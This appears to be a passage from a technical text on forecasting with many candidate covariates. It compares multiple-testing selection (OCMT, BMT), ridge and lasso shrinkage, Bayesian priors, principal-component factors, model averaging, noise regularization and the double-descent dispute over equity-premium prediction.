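A forecaster can test each candidate covariate instead of penalizing coefficients, and make the test stricter as the list of candidates gets longer. The "one covariate at a time, multiple testing" (OCMT) method does this. Alexander Chudik, George Kapetanios and Hashem Pesaran introduced it in 2018, and Chudik and colleagues later used it in work on relationships that change over time.

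The forecaster regresses the target on each of the K candidates separately, along with any variables that are to be in the model regardless, such as lags of the target. A candidate passes if its t-value, positive or negative, exceeds

$$c = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{0.05}{2K^{\delta}}\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a value of the standard normal distribution, and δ is usually 1. The threshold is 1.96 for one candidate, 3.02 for 20 and 3.3 for 52. The forecaster then tests the remaining candidates again, with those that passed now in the model and with a stricter threshold. When no more pass, least squares gives the final coefficients.

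If all 20 of the planner's candidates are useless, this procedure should choose at least one of them 5% of the time. With 40 independent observations, the true figure is about 9%, because t-values vary more in small samples than the normal distribution implies. That is still far below the 73% for BIC, and the planner would usually end up with the benchmark.

This protection also excludes some useful covariates. With 40 observations, a covariate needs a correlation of 0.44 to reach a t-value of 3.02, so it must appear to account for 19% of the variance. One that truly accounts for 10% is well worth including on its own, but it would pass only about a fifth of the time. When the series are persistent, however, more irrelevant covariates pass. Pesaran and Smith suggest a δ of 1.5 in that case, which raises the threshold for 52 candidates to 3.82.

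They applied both OCMT and the lasso to British inflation, using quarterly data starting in 1979 and 52 candidate covariates. OCMT usually chose fewer covariates than the lasso, but its choices were not always stable. In one version, for forecasts a year ahead, it chose the same three covariates each quarter until early 2021. With the data for the second quarter of 2021, it chose 12, and a quarter later it chose seven. OCMT repeatedly chose the exchange rate, which the lasso never chose.

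#### Boosting with multiple testing

OCMT can select proxies, covariates that have no effect of their own but correlate with one that does. If industrial output matters, GDP and factory employment will probably pass the first round too. Kapetanios and colleagues therefore propose boosting with multiple testing (BMT). In each round, BMT adds only the candidate with the largest t-value, then tests the others again with that covariate in the model. Once industrial output is in the model, GDP may no longer pass. BMT is in effect a forward stepwise search with a much stricter stopping rule, so it can still miss pairs of covariates that are useful only together.

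In the simulations, BMT found exactly the right covariates 89% of the time in the median design, compared with 84% for the adaptive lasso with the one-standard-error rule and 80% for MCP, while OCMT almost never did. The signal was strong, with the covariates that mattered contributing three times as much variance as the noise. Even so, BMT, the adaptive lasso, SCAD and MCP had similar forecast errors, so choosing the right covariates more often did not reliably improve the forecasts.

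Kapetanios and colleagues used 31 years of data to model toxic air emissions in the United States, with 245 economic indicators as candidate covariates. BMT chose one, the number of new homes authorized by building permits in the Midwest. OCMT chose that and nine others, eight of which were nearly the same series after allowing for the variables already in the model. The BMT model had a forecast error of about 0.7% over the last two years, and the OCMT model about 12%. But both methods chose covariates using all 31 years, including those two, so this was not a real forecasting test.

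#### The inflation forecasts

Their test on American inflation was fairer because it repeated the selection at each of 36 forecast dates. It used quarterly data and 200 candidates. The table shows the out-of-sample R² in percent. The benchmark for the first three columns is no change in inflation. For the last two, the benchmark is that inflation will on average stay at its current rate.

| Method | Change next quarter | Change in the 2nd quarter | Change in the 4th quarter | Average over 2 quarters | Average over 4 quarters |
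|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMT | 38.6 | −1.1 | −13.7 | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| OCMT | 29.1 | −0.2 | −3.1 | 29.5 | 43.8 |
| MCP | 19.3 | −3.3 | 1.2 | 39.9 | 47.8 |
| SCAD | 29.7 | −8.4 | −1.0 | 12.5 | 56.6 |
| Lasso, lowest-error penalty | 24.5 | −67.2 | −1.5 | −14.1 | −1.9 |
| Lasso, one-standard-error rule | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −8.7 |
| Past inflation only | 13.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 | 15.7 | 13.4 |

BMT forecast the next quarter best, using two covariates on average. Its mean squared error was 29% below that of the model using only past inflation. For the change in the second quarter ahead, every method did worse than the benchmark, and for the fourth quarter only MCP did better, by about 1%. These targets are differences between two successive future quarters, and apparently little in them is predictable. Average inflation was easier to forecast, partly because a single quarter's inflation is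 a noisy guide to the average of the next few.

The good results were also fragile. BMT's figure for the next quarter rose from 38% to 43% when Kapetanios and colleagues required every model to include the latest change in inflation, but fell to −23% when they required the latest two. Thirty-six forecasts are too few to tell which version would do better in future.

In *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting*, Grivas, Mandrup and Sauri (2026) tested BMT on a much larger scale, with daily forecasts over four years in six European markets. They selected from 562 candidate covariates, using 731 days of data at a time. BMT kept between four and nine covariates on average and the lasso kept more than 100, but their average errors were nearly equal. OCMT kept more than 250 and was clearly less accurate. The lasso may have kept so many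 partly because AIC was used to set its penalty. The test is not fully independent, because Grivas helped to develop BMT.

### Biased coefficients and proxies

All these methods can reduce the number of noise coefficients in a forecast, but they bias the coefficients that remain. Testing, like screening, exaggerates weak effects. A covariate that truly accounts for 10% of the variance has a correlation of 0.32 with the target. To pass OCMT with 20 candidates and 40 observations, it needs a sample correlation of at least 0.44, so if it passes, its coefficient will usually be too large by about 40% or more. The lasso counteracts this by shrinking the coefficients, but it also shrinks those of strong effects, which needed no correction.

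Selection also does not identify causes. Kapetanios and colleagues explain the link between Midwestern building permits and emissions by the region's reliance on coal, gas and intensive farming. They found this explanation after the method chose the covariate, and they caution that even a correctly selected predictive model does not by itself show what a policy would do. Permits can help forecast emissions as long as the two keep moving together, but the regression is not evidence that a state would reduce emissions by issuing fewer permits.

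## Keeping many covariates through shrinkage, factors and averaging

A forecaster who cannot tell which of 20 covariates matter can keep all 20 and limit how far noise moves their coefficients.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression resembles the lasso, but it penalizes the squares of the coefficients instead of their absolute sizes. It minimizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(y_t-b_0-\sum_{j=1}^{p}b_jx_{jt}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}b_j^2$$

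Shrinking a coefficient from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the penalty by 0.11λ, but shrinking one from 0.1 to 0 reduces it by only 0.01λ. Ridge therefore has little reason to remove a small coefficient entirely, and in practice it sets none to zero. If every series is a deviation from its average, the solution is

$$\hat b^{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where I is the identity matrix. Least squares has the same formula without λI. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the added term makes the inverse exist even when XᵀX alone has none, so ridge still gives a unique answer when there are more covariates than observations.

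With uncorrelated covariates of variance 1, ridge multiplies every least-squares coefficient by n/(n + λ). For n = 40 observations and λ = 40, this factor is one half, so coefficients of 0.6, 0.25 and −0.1 become 0.3, 0.125 and −0.05. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) describes an equivalent procedure of adding imaginary observations with a target of zero before applying least squares. Here, the planner would add 40 imaginary years in which the covariates varied as usual but consumption stayed at its average.

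Ridge keeps all 20 coefficients, but they respond less to noise than least-squares coefficients do. Wang and colleagues give its effective number of parameters as

$$\mathrm{df}=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}$$

The d² are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, and each measures how much one weighted combination of the covariates varied over the record. With 20 uncorrelated covariates and 40 observations, every d² is 40, so a penalty of 40 gives 20 × 40/(40 + 40), or 10 effective parameters.

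When covariates are correlated, some combinations of them vary less than others, and ridge shrinks the effects of those combinations more. If gas and oil prices have a correlation of 0.95, the eigenvalue, which measures this variation, is 78 for their common movement and 2 for the gap between them. With λ = 40, ridge keeps 66% of the estimated effect of the common movement and 5% of the effect of the gap, so the two prices together count as only 0.7 of a parameter. This works well if the prices matter because both measure the cost of energy, but badly if factories switch fuels according to the gap. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) adds that two identical covariates get identical coefficients, whereas the lasso may keep either one.

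### When selection wins and when shrinkage wins

Suppose the planner has 40 observations and 20 uncorrelated covariates of variance 1, and that their total signal variance is half the noise variance. If the signal is spread evenly, each covariate contributes 0.025σ². The error in each least-squares coefficient also adds σ²/40, or 0.025σ², to the expected squared forecast error. Above the unavoidable σ², the excess errors are:

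- Least squares on all 20 covariates adds 20 × 0.025σ² = 0.5σ².
- A forecast without covariates misses all the signal, which also adds 0.5σ².
- Ridge with λ = 40 halves each coefficient. That cuts the estimation variance to a quarter, or 0.125σ², and leaves half of each true coefficient out of the forecast, which adds another 0.125σ². The total is 0.25σ².

Choosing a subset of covariates in advance would not help the planner. Estimating each covariate's coefficient adds as much error as including the covariate removes, so the excess error is 0.5σ² whether the planner keeps two covariates, ten or all 20.

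Now suppose that two covariates hold all the signal. If the planner knows which two, keeping only those adds 0.05σ², a fifth of what ridge adds. But a planner who must find them by testing loses most of this advantage. The table gives the excess error in units of σ². In its last two rows, the planner calculates t-values using the known σ².

| Method | Signal spread over 20 covariates | Signal in 2 covariates |
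|---|---|---|
| No covariates | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Least squares on all 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ridge, λ = 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Least squares on the right 2, known in advance | – | 0.05 |
| Keep coefficients with a t-value beyond 2 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Keep coefficients with a t-value beyond 3.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

The two true coefficients are about 3.2 times their standard errors, so a threshold of 3.02 misses each of them nearly half the time. A threshold of 2 misses them less often but lets in more irrelevant covariates. If the two effects were twice as large, the tests would nearly always find them, and selection would easily give the best forecasts.

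Selection is better when a few covariates have effects several times their standard errors and the rest have almost none, or when the planner knows from outside the data which ones matter. Shrinkage is better when many covariates each have an effect about as large as the error in estimating it. Under those conditions, selecting covariates by testing did worse than using none.

The best penalty in this example is σ² divided by the average squared coefficient. The planner doesn't know this value and usually has to choose a penalty by cross-validation. A moderate mistake does little harm. Using half or twice the best penalty raises the excess error from 0.25σ² to 0.28σ², and using a quarter or four times the best penalty raises it to 0.34σ².

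These figures assume that the covariates are exactly uncorrelated over the 40 years. Covariates that are unrelated in the long run still have chance correlations in a short record, which is why the earlier formula gave an excess error of 1.05σ² for least squares instead of 0.5σ². *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) shows that these correlations make ridge behave as if its penalty were larger. By the paper's formulas, a penalty of 40 acts like one of about 51, and ridge's excess error rises only to about 0.28σ², a much smaller increase than for least squares.

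### Priors as shrinkage

A Bayesian forecaster reaches the same coefficients by another route:

1. Before looking at the target, state how large each coefficient is likely to be. This is the prior. A common choice is a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ².
2. Calculate how probable the observed data would be for each possible set of coefficients.
3. Multiply the two to get the posterior, the distribution of the coefficients given the data.
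4. Forecast with the average of the posterior.

With Gaussian noise, the posterior peaks at the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors divided by σ² plus the sum of squared coefficients divided by τ². Multiplying by σ² gives the ridge formula with λ = σ²/τ². In the example with evenly spread signal, τ² is 0.025σ², so λ is 40. This posterior is symmetric, so its peak is also its mean.

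Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, explain that the lasso's coefficients are the peak of the posterior under a Laplace prior. This prior has a sharp point at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so it suits a relationship with many negligible effects and a few large ones.

A prior can also include knowledge about particular coefficients. The Minnesota prior, described by Robert Litterman in 1986, is for models that forecast several economic series from the past values of all of them. Its two main assumptions are that a series' own past matters more than the past of other series, and that recent lags matter more than distant ones (Gruber and Kastner, 2022, *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*). The prior variance of a coefficient at lag r is proportional to 1/r², so the penalty on a fourth lag is 16 times that on a first.

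Penalizing later lags more heavily greatly reduces the number of effective parameters that lags add. Suppose the planner uses five covariates with four lags each and sets the penalty at 40 for first lags. The penalties on the later lags rise with the square of the lag, to 160, 360 and 640. If all the lags are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the 20 coefficients use about 4.3 effective parameters in total, fewer than five unpenalized first lags would. The heavier penalties cause more bias if a covariate takes four years to have its effect.

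### Common factors

Many economic series rise and fall together with the business cycle. If the target depends on that common movement, the forecaster can estimate the movement and use it as a single covariate. The usual method is principal components:

1. Scale all the covariates to mean zero and variance 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of the covariates that varies most over the record, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This is the first principal component.
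3. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and continue in the same way.
4. Choose how many components to keep as factors, usually with a criterion that weighs the variation they capture against their number.
5. Regress the target on the earlier values of these factors by least squares, and forecast from their latest values.

Suppose each of the 20 covariates has a correlation of 0.7 with an unobserved business cycle and that the rest of its variation is unrelated to the other series. One covariate explains 49% of the cycle's variance, three together explain 74% and all 20 explain 95%. Dropping 17 covariates would therefore lose information, even though each covariate has a coefficient of only 0.07 in the best linear forecast of the cycle from all 20. If the planner combines the covariates into one factor, there is one coefficient to estimate instead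 of 20, so estimation adds about 3% to the noise variance instead of 105%.

The forecaster calculates the components from the covariates alone, so noise in past consumption cannot influence which combinations come first. But the combination that varies most may not predict the target. With gas and oil prices, the first component is their common movement. A planner who keeps only that component loses the gap between the two prices, whereas ridge keeps a little of it. Ridge is a gradual version of the same method, because it shrinks every component by a factor of d²/(d² + λ) instead of keeping some whole and dropping the others.

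### Averages of many small models

A forecaster can also fit many small regressions and average their forecasts:

1. List the small models, for example every regression on three of the 20 covariates.
2. Fit each one by least squares.
3. Give each model a weight. The weights can be equal, or they can depend on how well each model accounts for the past data after allowing for its size.
4. Forecast with the weighted average.

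Equal weights do not have to be estimated. If the covariates are uncorrelated, each has the same coefficient in every model that includes it and a coefficient of zero in the others. Averaging all 1,140 three-covariate models therefore multiplies every least-squares coefficient by 3/20. In the example with evenly spread signal, this gives an excess error of 0.37σ², compared with 0.5σ² for any one of those models chosen in advance. Each covariate is in half of the 1,048,576 possible subsets, so averaging all of them halves every coefficient and gives the same forecast as ridge with λ = 40.

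Averaging shrinks the forecast less when the covariates move together. If consumption followed the business cycle in the factor example, a regression on any one covariate would capture part of the cycle. The average of the 20 single-covariate forecasts would then keep about half of the cycle's effect, whereas it keeps only a twentieth of each covariate's effect when the covariates are uncorrelated.

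Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2017) compared such averages with single models on six economic data sets. Averaging over models with at most five or ten covariates usually gave better forecasts than the single most probable model under the same limit. Several versions of the lasso and other selection methods beat the averages in only a few cases, by small margins.

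### Are economic relationships sparse or dense?

Giannone and colleagues had a broader question in mind. A sparse relationship favours selection and a dense one favours shrinkage, so they built a prior that allows both and let the data determine the mix. Each coefficient follows

$$b_j\sim\begin{cases}N(0,\sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q\end{cases}$$

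A spike-and-slab prior gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero (the spike) and a Gaussian distribution if it is not (the slab). The probability that a coefficient is nonzero is q, so a small q means that few covariates matter. The variance of the slab scales with γ², so a small γ² means strong shrinkage of the nonzero coefficients. Both q and γ² are unknown, and their posterior distribution indicates which values fit the data.

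Giannone and colleagues gave every value of q from 0 to 1 the same prior probability. They did the same for the share of variance that k candidate covariates explain, which for covariates of variance 1 is

$$R^2=\frac{qk\gamma^2}{qk\gamma^2+1}$$

The planner's example shows why this does not favour either an evenly spread signal or one concentrated in a few covariates. With 20 covariates, the evenly spread signal has q = 1 and γ² = 0.025, while a signal in two covariates has q = 0.1 and γ² = 0.25. Both give an R² of one third.

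The six data sets and the results for q were:

| Target | Candidate covariates | Observations | Share of covariates favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | About 23% |
| Long-run economic growth by country | 60 | 90 countries | All |
| US equity premium (stock returns minus the Treasury bill rate) | 16 | 68 years | All, but only weakly |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | An intermediate share |
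| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few |
| US court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 | All |

Only the murder data clearly favoured a sparse model. For industrial production, 23% corresponds to about 30 covariates, but the posterior was spread over many different sets that fit about equally well. In forecasting tests, models with a handful of covariates were generally less accurate, except for murder rates.

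The equity premium data set is the most like the planner's, with few yearly observations and many candidate covariates. The posterior for q hardly differed from the prior, and models of every size were about equally accurate. Its 68 years were too few to determine whether the relationship was sparse or dense, so 40 years of consumption data would probably be too few as well.

#### Doubts about the prior

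Fava and Lopes argue that the spike-and-slab prior itself pushes the result toward dense models. When the slab has a small variance, including a covariate with a tiny coefficient fits the data almost as well as excluding it, so the procedure includes many covariates that have almost no effect.

They tested this by adding two series of random numbers to each of five data sets. The procedure included the random series 2% and 4% of the time in the murder data, and between 12% and 21% of the time in the data on industrial production and court rulings. But it included them about 55% of the time in the data on growth by country, and 71% and 48% of the time in the equity premium data. These percentages are only rough guides because each data set had just two random series.

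Fava and Lopes then replaced the Gaussian slab with a distribution that makes large coefficients more likely. With the fattest tails they tried, only seven of the 130 covariates for industrial production had an inclusion probability above 50%. For court rulings, the number fell from 106 of 138 to 30. They still agree with Giannone and colleagues that nobody should assume sparsity without strong evidence. The dispute matters less for forecasting than one might expect from the inclusion probabilities, because a tiny coefficient gives nearly the same forecast as a zero.

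Giannone and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 100 covariates and 200 observations. It recovered the true share of relevant covariates fairly well when those covariates explained 25% or 50% of the variance. When they explained only 5%, the estimates clustered near zero, which understated how many covariates mattered.

#### The case for some sparsity

A relationship may also be both dense and sparse. Beyhum and Striaukas (2023), in *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models*, test whether a few covariates add explanatory power to a regression on common factors through movements that the factors don't explain. Gas prices, for example, might affect consumption both when they move with the business cycle and when they jump for other reasons.

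The test first removes the estimated factors from the target and every covariate, then checks whether the largest remaining association is too big to be due to chance, given the number of covariates. Beyhum and Striaukas applied it to monthly US data for 1980–2019, using each series in turn as the target. At the 5% level, the test found a sparse component for about half of the series, including 13 of 20 price series and 21 of 31 labour-market series but none of the ten housing series. For the stock returns of 728 companies, it found one in only 8%, little more than the 5% expected by chance.

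In the simulations, the test was seldom positive when there were many small, separate effects, so its positive results suggest a few larger ones. But the study tested for associations within the sample and did not measure whether adding the sparse component improved forecasts. It also used 480 months of data, 12 times as many observations as the planner has.

Gruber and Kastner compared forecasts using quarterly American data and priors that they ranked from sparse to dense. The best overall results came from priors at the sparse end that shrank a series' own lags and the lags of other series by separate amounts. But no prior was best for every variable or in every period, and they suggest averaging the models with weights that change over time.

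#### Sparsity depends on how the covariates are coded

Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, raise a more basic objection, that whether a relationship is sparse can depend on how the covariates are coded. Suppose monthly sales are level all year except for a peak in December. If the forecaster measures each month against January, only December has a nonzero coefficient, so the relationship is sparse. If the baseline is December, the other 11 months all have nonzero coefficients, so the relationship is dense. The choice of baseline changes the lasso's forecasts but not those from least squares.

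Kolesár and colleagues examined three published studies that had used lasso-type methods to choose control variables. Changes in coding that should not matter moved some estimates by two standard errors or more. Direct tests of the sparsity assumption tended to reject it in all three studies. One of these studies used the crime data from which Giannone and colleagues took their murder rates, the one data set that had seemed clearly sparse.

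They recommend least squares for estimating the effect of one variable, where bias is a serious fault, unless the covariates are nearly as many as the observations. A forecaster can accept some bias in return for less variance, so the advice does not apply to the planner's 20 covariates and 40 years. The warning about coding does apply to forecasts. A planner who uses the lasso should have a reason for the coding. For example, if factories respond to the gap between two prices, the planner can enter that gap as a covariate.

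### Adding noise covariates on purpose

Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, propose a form of shrinkage that looks like a mistake. They add hundreds or thousands of columns of random numbers to the real covariates:

1. Generate enough random columns that the covariates far outnumber the observations.
2. Fit the past data exactly. Many sets of coefficients do this, and the method uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, known as the ridgeless solution.
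3. Discard the coefficients on the random columns and forecast with the rest.
4. Repeat with new random columns, 50 times in their applications, and average the forecasts.

The random columns absorb part of the past movement in the target, and step 3 throws that part away. This leaves smaller coefficients on the real covariates. In matrix form, with X for the real covariates and Z for the random ones, the coefficients on the real covariates are

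$$\hat b = X^\top\big(XX^\top+ZZ^\top\big)^{-1}y$$

Ridge regression uses the same formula, with λI in place of ZZᵀ. On average, ZZᵀ equals I times the number of random columns, so adding 1,000 columns to a short series works much like a ridge penalty of 1,000. Liao and colleagues argue that random shrinkage causes slightly less bias than a fixed penalty of the same average size.

Extra lags of the target do not have this effect, because each one also removes an observation from the estimation sample. Liao and colleagues prove that, for an autoregression without a constant, the ridgeless forecast from 40 observations is exactly the same with 35 lags as with five.

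#### Forecasts of inflation, growth and the equity premium

Liao and colleagues tested the method on three targets. The first two rows of the table show mean squared errors, so lower is better. The other rows show out-of-sample R², in percent, relative to the historical average.

| Target | Noise method | Ridge | Lasso | Principal components | Real covariates | Total with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
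| Monthly change in US inflation | 0.982 | 1.102 | 1.103 | 1.122 | 102 | 526 |
| Economic growth by country | 0.940 | 1.193 | 1.262 | 1.073 | 60 | 396 |
| Yearly equity premium | 1.81 | −11.92 | −14.49 | −173 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Quarterly equity premium | 1.08 | −2.29 | −4.55 | −35.5 | 15 | 4,000 |
| Monthly equity premium | 0.37 | −1.59 | −0.46 | −8.8 | 15 | 12,000 |

The noise method was the most accurate in every row. The growth forecasts used 45 countries to fit the model, and without added noise the 60 real covariates gave a mean squared error of about 14. Principal components did worst on the yearly equity premium, which had only 20 years of data and for which the selection criterion gave ten factors, the maximum allowed.

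The noise method's gains over ridge are surprising because the two methods shrink in nearly the same way. In simulations where ridge used only the informative covariates, its mean squared error was at most about 3% higher than the noise method's. Much of the larger difference in the real data may come from how Liao and colleagues set the amount of shrinkage. They chose the number of random columns for inflation and the equity premium by testing forecasts in time order on an earlier period, but chose the ridge and lasso penalties by five-fold cross-validation.

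For the equity premium, there were about 50 times as many columns in total as observations. If the real covariates were uncorrelated with variance 1, a ridge penalty of that size would shrink each least-squares coefficient to only about 2% of its value. The winning forecasts were therefore probably close to a constant, and their small gains over the historical average are evidence that the covariates contained very little signal.

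#### Can removing noise covariates make a forecast worse?

Liao and colleagues also claim that perfect selection can harm a forecast. Even after a forecaster correctly removes every noise covariate, least squares may have to estimate almost as many coefficients as there are observations. With 102 informative covariates and 120 months, the same number of months as in the inflation data, the earlier formula gives an excess error of 102/17, or six times the noise variance. Keeping the noise covariates, adding more and using the ridgeless solution would shrink the coefficients and reduce this error.

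The proof assumes that the covariates predict the target only through a few common factors, so each informative covariate carries a small part of the signal. The sparse components that Beyhum and Striaukas found in many American series would violate that assumption. Using least squares after the selection also contributes to the harm, because it does not shrink the remaining coefficients. Judging by the simulations, a forecaster who knew the 102 informative covariates could apply ridge to them and do nearly as well without any random columns.

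## More parameters than observations: the dispute over stock return forecasts

Liao and colleagues added random columns to their data as an indirect form of shrinkage. Another group of finance researchers makes the bolder claim that stock market forecasts can keep improving as the number of coefficients rises far above the number of observations. Their best-known model has up to 12,000 coefficients and is fitted to only 12 months of data. If they are right, a short series limits forecasts much less than the earlier formulas imply.

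Their target is the American equity premium, the return on shares minus the return on Treasury bills.

### The record of the usual covariates

In 2008 Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested the covariates that earlier studies had proposed for forecasting stock returns, such as dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. Most did not forecast returns out of sample any better than the historical average return. A "kitchen sink" regression on all the covariates at once fitted past returns well but forecast much less accurately than the historical average.

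Error in the estimated coefficients explains much of this. A covariate that truly accounts for 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns improves forecasts only after about 200 months of data, or 17 years. If 15 covariates together account for 2%, a regression on all of them needs about 750 months, or 63 years, to forecast as well as the historical average return. These figures are probably too low, because the covariates change slowly and a new value can lie well outside the range of the old ones.

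Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data through 2021. They tested 29 newer variables from 26 papers, along with the original 17. Their samples included the years in which the variables were discovered, which should have made the variables look better than they are. Even so, more than a third of the 29 no longer had a statistically significant relationship with the equity premium in-sample. Half of the others forecast poorly out of sample. Only a few did reasonably well on both tests.

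An earlier version of the study, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists 54 tests on data to 2020, some of which use the same variable at different frequencies. The out-of-sample R² was negative in 38 of them. One variable had an in-sample t-value of 3.4 but an out-of-sample R² of −2.2%. Another had a large positive coefficient in the first half of the record and a negative one in the second, and its out-of-sample R² was −11.6%. The best out-of-sample R² was 16.7%, for yearly forecasts from a measure of company accounts, but a few high values among 54 tests could be due to luck.

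### Why error can fall again

The out-of-sample error of least squares rises without limit as the number of parameters, p, approaches the number of observations, n. When p exceeds n, the usual choice is the ridgeless or minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. Liao and colleagues used this solution.

An extreme example shows why additional columns can then reduce the error. Suppose the only past observation is a return of 2%, and every column had the value 1 in that month. With one column, the coefficient must be 2. With 100 columns, the exact fit with the smallest coefficients sets each to 0.02. Now suppose each column is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in a new month, independently of the others. With one column, the forecast is 2 or −2, so its variance is 4. With 100 columns, most of the small contributions cancel and the variance is 0.04. In their lecture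 slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation in general terms. More columns allow more exact fits, and the smallest of these has smaller coefficients.

For independent Gaussian columns of variance 1, the calculation is short. The ridgeless coefficients are

$$\hat b = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$$

The target y is Xβ + ε, where β holds the true coefficients. Substituting this splits b̂ into a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is the projection of β onto the n directions that the past data cover, out of p possible directions. On average it keeps a share n/p of the signal and loses the rest. The noise part has variance σ² times the trace of the expected inverse of XXᵀ, which is n/(p − n − 1). If S is the variance of the signal, the expected error is

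$$\sigma^2+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}+\Big(1-\frac{n}{p}\Big)S$$

The variance term is the earlier formula with n and p swapped. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2026) gives the large-sample versions of both terms, which depend only on the ratio of p to n.

With 12 observations, the values are:

| Columns (p) | Error added by noise (in σ²) | Share of signal learned |
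|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.20 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 14 | 12 | 86% |
| 24 | 1.09 | 50% |
| 120 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1,200 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 12,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Statisticians call this pattern double descent because error can fall as a small model grows, rise to a peak near p = n, and then fall again. At 12,000 columns, noise adds almost no error, but the model has also learned almost nothing, so its forecasts are close to zero. Zero is the average if the series are deviations from their averages.

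In the formula, the ridgeless fit removes Sn/p from the average's error and adds σ²n/(p − n − 1), so it beats the average only if S exceeds σ²p/(p − n − 1). That threshold is always above σ², so the signal would have to account for more than half of the target's variance. Laguerre (2026) notes in *Is sophistication a panacea?* that the R² of return forecasts rarely exceeds 5%. With a signal that weak, the error in the second descent falls toward that of the average but never below it.

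A ridge penalty can bring the error slightly below that of the average. But if S is 5% of σ² and the signal is spread evenly over 12,000 columns, even the best penalty reduces the mean squared error by only about 0.0002%.

These figures are only illustrative, because real columns are not independent. If the columns are strongly correlated, 12 months of data can provide some information about many coefficients at once, and the table may understate how much the model learns.

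### The argument for very large models

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) make this claim in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They note that nobody knows the true relationship between the covariates and returns. It may be curved, and the effect of one covariate may depend on another. A linear regression on a few covariates misses such effects, whereas a model with many flexible terms can approximate them. The flexible model has more coefficients to estimate, but shrinkage limits the resulting variance. Kelly and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the gain from a better approximation outweighs the harm from the added variance. In their slides, they advise researchers to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of terms.

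Their test used monthly data for the American stock market from 1926 to 2020:

1. Take 15 covariates, namely 14 from Goyal and Welch's study and the market's return in the previous month.
2. Give each covariate a random weight, add up the weighted values, and take the sine or cosine of the sum. The result is one random feature. Repeat with new weights to create up to 12,000 features.
3. Fit a ridge regression of the next month's return on the features, using the latest 12 months and no constant.
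4. Forecast the next month's return and invest in the market in proportion to the forecast. Then move forward one month and repeat.

All 12,000 random features are functions of the same 15 covariates, so they add no new data. They let the researchers increase the number of coefficients without looking for more covariates. Here p is the number of features, not the number of covariates.

Kelly and colleagues judged the forecasts mainly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the Treasury bill rate divided by its standard deviation. Doubling every forecast doubles both the average and the standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same. A strategy can therefore have a good Sharpe ratio even when its forecasts are far too large and have a negative out-of-sample R². R² is more relevant for the electricity planner, whose costs depend on the size of each error.

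The largest models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, and performance generally improved as the number of features rose beyond 12. The strategy's alpha, the part of its return that exposure to the market doesn't explain, had a t-value of 2.9. According to earlier slides by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, also titled *The Virtue of Complexity*, the strategy almost never bet against the market and cut its investment to nearly zero before 14 of 15 recessions. *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) reported similar results for other types of asset, including from models with fewer than 20 observations and tens of thousands of features.

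According to both sets of slides, the finding does not justify adding arbitrary covariates. Kelly and colleagues recommend including every plausibly relevant covariate and allowing for nonlinear effects. So even if their claim is correct, it is not a reason to add 200 unrelated series to an electricity forecast.

### Forecasts as weighted averages of recent returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, examined what the model actually does with 12 months of data. With more features than observations, the ridgeless forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 past returns. Each weight depends on how closely the covariates in that past month resemble the current ones. For a large number of random features, the similarity of two months is approximately

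$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\right)$$

where x and x′ are the two months' lists of 15 covariate values, the double bars measure the distance between them, and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The forecaster could calculate this directly from the 15 covariates without creating any features.

With a century of data, the method would be sensible, because it would average the returns that followed past months with similar interest rates, share valuations and so on. But with 12 months of slow-moving covariates, the most similar month is nearly always the latest one. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to recent returns, which makes it a form of momentum strategy, investing more after the market has risen. When the covariates are volatile, the months resemble one another less and all the weights shrink. Since volatility tends to increase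 around recessions, this could explain why the strategy sold before them.

To test this explanation, Nagel built a simple strategy with weights that decline linearly over the past 12 returns, scaled down when the covariates are volatile. The t-value of its alpha was 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the strategy with 12,000 features. The second figure is lower than the 2.9 found by Kelly and colleagues because Nagel, unlike them, did not scale returns by their recent volatility. Controlling for the simple strategy reduced the large model's alpha by about two-thirds and left it statistically insignificant.

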